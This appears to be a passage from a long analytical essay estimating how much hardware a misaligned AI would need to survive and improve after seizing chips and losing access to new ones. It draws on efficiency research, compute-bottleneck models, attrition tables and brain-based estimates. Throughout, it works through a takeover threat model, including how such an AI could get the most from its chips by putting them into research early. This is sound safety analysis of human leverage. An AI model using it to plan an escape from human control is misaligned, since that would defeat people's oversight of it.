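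Distillation from a much larger model added 15 points to a smaller model's score on GPQA Diamond without increasing its size. Over roughly the next six months, the model size needed to reach that score fell eightfold. But the smallest model scored 22 points lower on MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects. Its developers may have trained it for questions like those in GPQA, or 4 billion parameters may be too few to store so many facts. An AI running a power grid would need both factual knowledge and reasoning ability.

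More recent evidence is less direct. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May 2026 finding that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, but this covers open models of any size, including ones that need a whole server. AI Engineer (2026) reports a forecast by the speaker Ahmad Osman that a new, more efficient model running on one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models, by late 2027. GLM-5.2 itself would not fit on the card. The forecast implies a wait of about 18 months, though Osman calls the estimate conservative.

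### A million questions on local hardware

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested small models on a much larger set of one million questions. About half were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For the chat prompts, a small model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as a large model's. The study ran more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip, from one in an Apple desktop computer to data-centre GPUs. Each model used at most 20 billion parameters per token.

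The small models together handled 88.7% of the questions, but this figure assumes that somebody picks the best small model for each question, and an AI facing a new problem has no answer key to choose with. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, handled 71.4%. Choosing the best answer afterwards raises the score of a large group of models, because one model's lucky guess can make up for another's mistake. On a set of graduate-level questions, the small models scored 77.0% this way and the frontier models only 66.5%, probably because there were more small models to choose from.

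The study's main measure, accuracy divided by the power the chip draws, improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. An AI with no new chips could get only the gain from better models. That gain reflects a rise in the share of questions a local model could handle, from 23.2% to 71.3%, not a threefold cut in hardware. The share can't exceed 100%, so it can grow by at most another factor of 1.4.

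The better models also needed more memory. GPT-OSS-120B takes about 60 GB at 4 bits. Mixtral 8x7B, one of the older models in the comparison, fits on a 24 GB card. An AI that had only that card could not have fit GPT-OSS-120B in the card's memory.

Single questions are also a weak test of the work an AI would have to do without people. Agent tasks can take 20 to 100 turns, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. If each step of a 20-step task succeeded 88.7% of the time and no mistake could be repaired, the whole task would succeed only 9% of the time. But real agents recover from many errors, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues report the same general pattern on two multi-turn benchmarks as on the single questions.

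Their most useful result for the efficiency reply may be a simulation of sending easy questions to small models and the rest to large ones. This saved 60% to 80% of the computation, and a system that chose the right model 80% of the time still achieved about 80% of the possible savings. An AI could keep a few large copies for hard problems and give routine work to small ones, much as Byrnes imagined an autopilot handling a robot's ordinary movements.

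### Fitting a model and running it usefully

A model can run even when it is far too big for the computer's memory. In July 2026, Ferreira reported in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* on a demonstration that ran a 1.5 TB model with 25 GB of memory. Holding that model entirely in GPU memory would take nineteen 80 GB chips. Ferreira calls the demonstration slow but "a start."

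The model runs slowly because only a sixtieth of it fits in memory at once, and the computer has to keep fetching the rest from slower storage. A model that uses 32 billion parameters per token at 4 bits each, as Kimi-K2.5 does, needs 16 GB of weights for each token. If none of them were already in memory, a drive that reads 5 GB per second would take about three seconds to supply them, so the model would generate about 0.3 tokens per second.

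Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users find acceptable. At that speed, a model writes about 100,000 tokens in 48 minutes, so that is a reasonable size for a long agent task. The speeds in this table are assumptions, not measurements of Colibrì:

| Tokens per second | Time to write 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 35 | 48 minutes |
| 5 | 5.6 hours |
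| 1 | 28 hours |
| 0.3 | 3.9 days |

The model also has to process the result of every command it runs. A long result can use nearly all the experts, and loading their 500 GB of weights from the same drive takes 100 seconds. Over 150 commands, that adds about four hours.

An AI with plenty of time could design a machine part this way, but it could not control a robot in real time or respond to a failing power station. The demonstration still matters for human leverage because it adds ordinary computers to the hardware an AI could use. An AI that had lost its last large server might still be able to run, very slowly, on an office PC.

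It would be a poor substitute for a data centre, where many tasks can share the work of reading the weights. Epoch AI models a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on prompts of 8,000 tokens. Ignoring practical inefficiencies, the time to write 1,000 tokens for each of B tasks is limited by memory speed to about

868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds, and each task adds half a millisecond for its own cache. One task takes 0.87 seconds and 800 tasks take 1.27 seconds, so the rack does 800 times the work in less than 1.5 times as long. Running many copies of an AI together therefore takes far less hardware per task than running one alone. This gives inference its own efficiency gain that depends on scale, and an AI loses some of that gain as failing chips force it to run fewer copies.

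Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs worldwide could together generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. If each agent generates 35 tokens per second, one GPU could support about 170 agents with short prompts or four with long ones. The long prompts are closer to agent work, where the context grows with every step.

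### Newer chips and better software

Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures are based on chip sales, and the first uses the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to compare hardware. The index counts memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that software is getting more work out of the same chips.

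The extra factor of about 1.8 therefore seems to come mostly from newer chips being better suited to inference. An AI without replacement chips would get little or none of the 4.6-fold growth.

NVIDIA's figures also show large gains between hardware generations. The company reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, and *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives the next system up to 30 times the output of the GB300 for the same power. These are the company's best cases, and they measure work per unit of electricity, not per chip. They still suggest that an AI that had to keep its old hardware would miss much of the recent fall in the cost of running agents.

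Some large gains came on unchanged chips. DataCentreNews UK reports that Nvidia credits software with improving fast-response performance on its GB200 by up to fivefold within four months. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how Maxwell, the company's AI for optimising code, improved the software that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200 chips. The improved software's peak output was three times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, and a single server could handle 1,024 agent sessions at once. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5× a year, a threefold gain equals about 14 months of progress.

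This is good evidence for the efficiency reply, since an AI developed the improvements using only four GPUs. But the gain was largest on busy servers, and a lone agent ran only about 30% faster than on the best published alternative. With 64 to 256 sessions, the new software was within about 10% of the most that doubleAI thinks the hardware could produce. Further savings on that model would have to come from changing the model, so gains of this kind soon reach a limit, as gains from compression do.

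### Cheaper tasks and rising demand for chips

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, even though each task needs less computation every year. Demand for chips keeps growing because people use the savings to do more. If a task takes a third of the computation it used to but people run ten times as many tasks, they need about 3.3 times as much computing in total.

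Epoch AI estimates that token use is growing about tenfold a year. Efficiency adds to this growth by making more uses affordable. Tasks have also become longer. Koparkar cites data showing that agent work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, and Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic.

An AI whose only goal was to keep doing the same work would not face this pressure, because it could use each efficiency gain to do that work on fewer chips. Rising demand for chips mostly reflects what people choose to do with cheaper AI, so it is weak evidence against the idea that efficiency gains could let a misaligned AI need fewer chips.

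Keeping its present abilities might not be enough for a misaligned AI. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A model like these could not keep a chip industry going with only its present abilities. A more capable AI might be able to, but rebuilding that industry would keep giving it new tasks, and its demand for computing could rise just as people's has.

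The number of chips an AI needs also depends on how much work it has to do. Suppose it had to replace 30 million workers, in line with Cotra's guess, and needed 1 million output tokens a day for each, Epoch AI's estimate of what an average Meta employee uses. It would have to generate about 350 million tokens per second, or 6% of what the world's Blackwell GPUs could generate at the end of 2025 with 25,000-token prompts. Some Apple engineers reportedly have a budget that would buy 25 million tokens a day from Kimi K2.6. If the AI needed that many tokens per worker, it would take 145% of the same Blackwell capacity.

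Both rates come from people who use AI as a tool, so an AI doing the whole job might need more. If it controlled all those GPUs, its software never improved, and the chips wore out along the curve used earlier, it would have enough for about 11 years at the lower rate. At the higher rate, it would have too few from the first day.

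## Evidence on efficiency research with few chips

An AI whose chips were failing would have less hardware each year to run its AI researchers and their experiments. People disagree about how much this would slow its search for more efficient algorithms.

### The hardware behind 36 innovations

Many methods in today's models came from modest experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted how fast the hardware was. The inventors of the Transformer used one machine with eight older GPUs, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

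Barnett then found that a cap of eight H100s, which is one ordinary server, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. A cap on total operations at the number used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation to validate, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some of these nine did need fast hardware. ZeRO, which divides a training run among many GPUs, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s, though an AI with only eight GPUs would have little use for it.

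The half of the innovations that took little compute to develop may also account for more than half of the benefit. Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by their benefit, and this half includes the Transformer, which produced most of the gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach's team.

However, Barnett's figures miss failed experiments, which papers mostly leave out. Company accounts suggest that this missing work is large. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never released. If an innovation took ten times as much computation as its paper reports,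 an AI with eight GPUs could still develop it but would need ten times as long.

The need to validate methods at large scale is harder to avoid. Researchers often introduce a method on small models and leave others to show that it works on large ones, and Barnett mostly counts only the first step. With eight GPUs, an AI might invent a better design for a giant model but have no way to check it. This matters less if the AI is designing small successors, because it can test them at full size, but it would then miss some of the gains that depend on scale.

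The hardware used to develop new methods has also been growing quickly. Leaving out the innovations that needed almost no computation, the FLOP used rose 2.53× a year and the speed of the hardware 2.14× a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. If an AI lost its chip supply that year with 30,000 of these GPUs, it could at first run 30 typical projects at once. Four years later, it would have about 26,000 left if they wore out along the curve used earlier, and a typical project would take 21,000, so it could run only one. After five years, it could not run a typical project at all.

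That calculation is probably too pessimistic for the AI. The trend describes the hardware that researchers used, which grew partly because more was available, and they may have been able to manage with much less. Barnett expects researchers who are short of chips to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. An AI could also run the same experiment for longer on fewer chips.

### DeepSeek-V3 under export controls

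The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which creates a rough natural experiment in doing research with limited hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, about eleven times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues rate as comparable to V3 or worse. V3 took about 57 days to train on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs, where 30.84 million GPU-hours would have taken nearly 21 months.

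Sanderson and colleagues infer that better algorithms could increase capabilities even if growth in computing power suddenly stopped. They acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even if the figures are right, the elevenfold saving applies only to training. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, so at the same precision its weights need 1.7 times as much memory as Llama's 405 billion. An AI that switched from a design like Llama's to one like V3's would need far fewer chips to train a successor but more chips to hold one copy of it.

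DeepSeek was also much better supplied than a misaligned AI would be. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer. That is ten times as many GPUs as the cluster that trained V3, and the reported 2.788 million GPU hours exclude earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek's stock was limited but not shrinking. The two companies had stockpiled H800s before the US banned their export to China in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post, and had ordered many more GPUs of a type that Nvidia could still sell there.

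The company could also build on the discoveries of research groups with far more computing power, which had already found that large Transformers work and roughly how to train them.

### Chinese labs in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the gap in ability between the best Chinese and American models stayed about the same. Epoch AI considers three ways that labs with a tenth of the computing power might keep up.

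Labs with few chips could try to compensate by inventing better methods than their rivals, copying what others have found, or training their models on answers from stronger ones, which developers loosely call distillation. Epoch AI concludes that all three together probably don't make up for the difference in hardware. It doubts that these labs will invent better methods, because the richest labs can test more ideas and have produced many of the most important ones, including reasoning models. Copying can be fast, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, but richer labs can copy too. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the necessary computation several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

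In November 2026, Chinese labs started to lose some of these advantages. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence to give Chinese companies access to large amounts of advanced computing in overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.ai missed the planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has also delayed its next model. Running models has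 also become harder. Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026) describes reports that DeepSeek cut off free users' long conversations to save computing power.

GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released the same month while GLM-5.5 was late, is an example of the efficiency reply. Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, which would mean it needs about a third as much memory as they do.

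GLM-5.4 is the closer parallel for an AI that only wants to keep its present abilities. The delays mostly affect larger and more capable models, which such an AI could do without. It would have no stronger model to learn from, but it could distil itself. It would lose the steady supply of ideas from thousands of outside researchers. Every Chinese lab has had that supply, so their record cannot show how fast an isolated AI would improve.

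### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Economists would describe the problem with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into research to what comes out. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this one:

pace of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power available for research and L is the amount of thinking that researchers do, whether they are people or AIs. Both are set to 1 at today's level. Forethought gives them equal weight, so α is 0.5. The number ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, no amount of thinking fully makes up for a lack of experiments. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves

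maximum pace = α^(1/ρ) × K

One study of labour and machinery in US manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. Critics at Epoch AI used that figure to argue that AI research would soon run short of computing power. If ρ is −0.4, progress with today's chips could reach at most 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, times its present pace.

Forethought was asking how fast software could improve on a fixed stock of chips. For an AI whose chips are failing, the important feature of the formula is that the maximum pace is proportional to K:

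| ρ | Maximum pace with all chips | With 10% of chips | With 1% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7× | 0.57× | 0.06× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× | 102× | 10× |

If ρ is −0.2, an AI with unlimited thinking and a tenth of its chips could still improve its software three times as fast as developers do today. But its thinking would be limited, because its researchers run on the same failing chips.

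Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Estimates from other industries come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can also often learn from very small models, whereas a factory can't test a new washing machine at a thousandth of its size. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Forethought puts the chance that software alone could multiply effective training computation by 100,000 in less than a year at 10% to 40%. It calls these numbers very tentative.

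One objection is that the useful experiments are the ones close in size to the largest models, and better algorithms don't reduce the computing power those experiments need. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has fallen for ten years without slowing progress. Henry Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is only partly persuaded. He points out that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal methods that would look useless on a handful of chips.

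The available data do not settle whether efficiency research can progress with few chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more computing per researcher when computing becomes cheap relative to wages, researchers and computing are probably good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that a shortage of computing power does not cap progress. When they measured computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Both estimates rest on 27 observations and assume that research computing was always a third of training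 computing.

The second result would hinder a lab that keeps building larger models more than an AI that is trying to shrink. The number of full-size experiments the AI can run is its research computing divided by the computation needed to train the planned model. If it has lost 90% of its chips but is designing a successor that takes a tenth as much computation to train, it can run as many full-size experiments as before.

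### The effect of losing four fifths of the chips

A commenter on an AI forum offers a rougher but more convenient estimate. It sets ρ to 0, so the pace of research depends on computing power raised to a fixed exponent. With an exponent of 0.5 and the same human researchers, cutting computing power to a fifth slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.

The loss is greater if AIs do all the research, because fewer chips also means fewer researchers. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, so the commenter gives their number a further exponent of 0.5. The slowdown is then 5^(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5), or about 3.3, which the commenter rounds up to 3.5. These exponents are informed guesses, but they reflect a real competition for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that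 the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

By this estimate, developers who make software 2.5× as efficient each year would make it only 1.6× as efficient each year with a fifth of their chips, and a fully automated lab with the same cut would make it 1.3× as efficient. A 1.3× yearly gain would still offset losing 23% of the chips every year. But the estimate is for a one-time cut, and a stock of chips that keeps shrinking would be a harder problem.

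### Improvement and attrition together

Better software speeds up later research because the same chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. But each idea can be found only once, and the easy ones are found first, so further improvements get harder to find.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1, an AI on a fixed stock of chips would improve at a steady rate. Its progress would accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1. Tadepalli estimated a 2.1-fold gain for each doubling of effort, which corresponds to an r of 1.07. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52, so progress could either accelerate or slow down. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, based partly on the same data.

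Neither estimate guarantees that AIs could keep research going without people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on a capability index made research 15% more productive. They put the gain over the past two years at about 9% per point, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that probably overstates the benefit. In Tadepalli's simulations with fixed hardware, AI progress accelerates in 49% of cases, but the simulations leave out the computing power that experiments need.

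Putting r together with the forum estimate gives a simple model of research under attrition:

growth rate of efficiency = G × k^0.75 × E^(0.75 − 0.75/r)

G is the growth rate at the start, k is the share of chips still working, and E is the total efficiency gain so far. The exponent 0.75 comes from the fully automated case above. If r is 1, the exponent on E is zero and the pace depends only on the surviving chips. If r is 0.5, the exponent on E is −0.75, so a tenfold gain in efficiency slows further progress by a factor of 5.6.

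The table applies this to chips that wear out along the curve used earlier. The last three columns give the number of copies the AI could run, E × k, as a multiple of its starting number, assuming it always spends the same share of its chips on research.

| Years without new chips | Chips still working | r = 1, starting at 2.5× a year | r = 1, starting at 1.3× a year | r = 0.5, starting at 2.5× a year |
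|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 14 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 78% | 63 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 37% | 180 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 14% | 130 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 13 | 1.4% | 18 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the first case, software efficiency improves faster than the AI loses chips for a little over eight years, compared with more than twelve if the pace of research did not depend on chips. Research then nearly stops. The software is about 940 times as efficient after ten years as at the start, and it never gets past about 1,350 times. Even so, the AI has more copies than it began with until the sixteenth year.

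The second case might describe an AI that seized only a fifth of the hardware its developers had used for research. Its workforce never triples and is back to its original size after ten years. The third case starts as fast as the first, but ideas run out sooner, and the workforce begins to shrink in the sixth year.

If r were high, attrition would barely affect the research. With r = 2 and efficiency initially growing 2.5× a year, the formula gives infinite efficiency in just under three years. Infinite efficiency is impossible, but the result means that the AI would reach whatever limits exist while about 95% of its chips still worked. With slower attrition, at a constant 9% of chips a year, the workforce in the first case would keep growing for 32 years, though only if software could become more than 100,000 times as efficient.

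In all of these cases, the AI would do best to put its chips into research early. In the first case, half of all the doublings in software efficiency happen within about four years. The AI could speed this up by putting nearly all its chips into research at the start, but it would then have few copies left to run power plants, build robots or learn how to make chips.

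## Theoretical estimates of the least hardware an AI needs

In one of the scenarios above, an AI with failing chips makes its software 1,350 times as efficient before its research stops. This is possible only if the AI's work can be done with that little computation, and the scenario sets no minimum. Most estimates of the minimum start from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

### Counting signals in the brain

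Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a person can. His main method is to count the signals that pass between brain cells. A neuron fires by sending out an electrical pulse, which reaches other neurons through connections called synapses. This gives

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

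A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks that each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average. Some earlier estimates assumed about 100, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that. One study found that even an average of 1.8 pulses per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

A signal raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse. A computer can imitate this with a single addition, so the low estimate is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s. The high estimate allows up to 100 FLOP per signal, to cover learning and details that simple addition leaves out, which gives 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

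These figures estimate how much hardware would be enough, not the least an AI could need. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. Counting the bricks in the existing bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

The estimates could also be too low. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of a neuron's chemistry matters, and Carlsmith warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures. At an earlier workshop on copying whole brains in software, the consensus seemed to be that a copy would need between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

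### The case for one gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lowers Carlsmith's range. He traces the estimate of 10^15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and prefers 10^14. He also thinks one FLOP per signal is enough. Together, these changes give an estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a computer that imitates the neurons one by one.

Byrnes then argues that imitating neurons is wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Similarly, a program that ran the brain's learning method directly might need only a hundredth of the computation of one that simulated the cells. Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for the factor of 100, but he illustrates the principle with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at 3 megahertz.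 Programs that imitated it well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz PCs, while a programmer struggled to make a perfect imitation run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC.

Dividing by 100 would give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. Byrnes uses 10^14 FLOP/s as a cautious figure, and the RTX 4090, a top gaming card in January 2023, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Mainly for this reason, he is 75% confident that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed. He is 85% confident that one high-end gaming PC from 2033 could do it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

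The AI's knowledge also has to fit in memory. Byrnes guesses that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this comes to about 10^10 bits. Scaling to the whole cortex gives 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 GB. After a commenter mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB. He kept the 75% figure, although 100 GB is about four times the memory of an RTX 4090.

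Byrnes's estimate is for an algorithm that nobody has, one that matches von Neumann at science and has had about three years of improvement. His biggest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and so use far more hardware. An AI that had lost its chip supply would have to find and refine the algorithm itself. If it had a one-in-five chance of doing so before its chips failed, the chance that it could eventually run on one gaming PC would be 15% rather than 75%.

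Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is far lower. He has said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that humans might eventually run one on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. One objection is that handling live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which exceeds the 286's speed. A low-resolution camera would weaken that objection, but the 286 also supports only 16 MB of memory, which Byrnes doubts could hold enough knowledge of the world. Yudkowsky thought that people might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to the 1995 target, but under the wear-out curve used earlier, an AI would have almost no chips left after 15 years.

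### Memory bandwidth and sparse wiring

Several commenters on Byrnes's post objected that the estimate should count memory fetches instead of arithmetic. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, because it can then reuse each number it fetches from memory. A single brain-like AI thinking one thought at a time would have little chance to do this. If every operation needs a new byte, an AI that performs 10^14 operations a second must fetch 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes a second, so the AI would need 100 of these GPUs.

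The brain's wiring is also sparse, with each neuron connecting to only a small share of its neighbours. A GPU that treats the wiring as a dense block spends most of its operations multiplying by zero. The same commenter estimates that this inefficiency would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s.

An engineer who designs AI chips considered memory size the main problem. With 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and one byte per connection, the weights take 68 TB. The engineer concluded that running such a network would take 960 A100s, although a few dozen could handle the arithmetic.

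| Estimate | What sets the requirement | Hardware for one human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 FLOP/s | About 1 RTX 4090 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 FLOP/s | 12 RTX 4090s |
| Commenter on bandwidth | 10^14 bytes per second | 100 RTX 4090s |
| Chip engineer | 68 TB of memory | 960 A100s |
| David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad | 10^17 FLOP/s | 1,200 RTX 4090s |
| Median of 108 forecasters on the site Metaculus | 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 3,600 RTX 4090s |

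The rows based on FLOP/s count only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that computers have all the memory and bandwidth they need, so he warns that his figures do not show which real computers would be enough.

Byrnes replies that the high estimates copy each of the brain's connections onto the chip, which no programmer would need to do. A synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so the brain may need a thousand synapses to use one fact in a thousand calculations, while a computer can store the fact once and reuse it. Existing models for language, speech, vision and movement use 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 TB. He also doubts that an AI has to search everything it knows for each thought. People often can't recall something until they get a hint, which suggests that most of their memory is inactive at any moment.

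The commenter who raised the bandwidth problem answered that there is a trade-off between small size and fast computation, so a compressed brain would need more operations. The brain also learned language from perhaps a hundredth of the text that GPT-3 needed, and its many spare connections may have made this possible. Byrnes finds this argument coherent but thinks it is mostly wrong. If it is right, it would matter a great deal for an AI trying to make chips, because the AI would have to learn many skills from very few examples.

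Today's models support both sides in part. Kimi-K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so at 35 tokens per second it performs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Byrnes's figure. But its 595 GB of weights would fill the memory of 25 RTX 4090s. Although it falls short of the scientist Byrnes has in mind, it shows that a model can do a lot of skilled work with less arithmetic, but much more memory, than he allows. Memory therefore looks like the tighter limit on running a single copy.

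Bandwidth is less of a problem when many copies of an AI share each reading of the weights. But Byrnes expects a real AGI to keep changing its weights as it learns. Copies that learned different things would have different weights, and most of the saving in bandwidth would disappear.

### A floor set by stored facts

Better methods can let a smaller model do the same reasoning, but facts that can't be worked out from other facts have to be stored somewhere. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how much room such facts take up in a model. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist.

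Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in knowledge scores. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token, so these models still need many parameters in total to store knowledge. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by only about 2 points on average.

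Li then looked for progress over time in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). If the Densing Law held for facts, they would have risen by 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

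Slow progress is still possible even though the result is indistinguishable from zero. Scores rise by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in model size, so a gain of 0.13 points a month would let a model shrink by a factor of about 1.3 a year without losing facts. The top of the interval would allow a factor of 1.8. Refusals may also hide some progress, because Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Outside reviewers found that the scoring in an earlier version of the paper did not match its description, and the mismatch had a large effect on Li's estimates of the size of closed models. The corrected version still finds no significant improvement over time.

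Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found in controlled experiments that a model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes only 8 bits of memory. Li cites a later estimate of 3.6. These figures give a lower bound on the size of a model:

parameters ≥ bits of knowledge / bits stored per parameter

Byrnes first attributed 10^11 bits of information to a human brain. Storing that much takes at least 28 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 50 billion at 2 bits each. If each parameter occupies 8 bits of memory, the total is 28 to 50 GB, too much for one RTX 4090. His revised limit of 100 GB is closer to 10^12 bits, which would take 280 to 500 GB, or four to seven data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each. An AI that held this much information and started on 30 such GPUs could shrink its memory use only five- to ninefold before losing information.

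This floor applies to current designs, in which each parameter takes 8 bits of memory but holds only 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge. Better software could therefore cut memory use by a factor of 2.2 to 4, but no further without losing facts. The floor is also for a single set of weights, which many tasks can share, so it constrains how few chips an AI can run on much more than how many tasks it can run at once. A floor of four to seven GPUs would give people very little leverage over an AI that started with thousands.

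### Disks and unwritten knowledge

A small AI model could look facts up on a disk instead of keeping them all in its weights. One 10 TB disk can hold as many bits as 22 to 40 trillion parameters can. Li acknowledges that a model with access to stored documents could score well on the test without memorising the answers.

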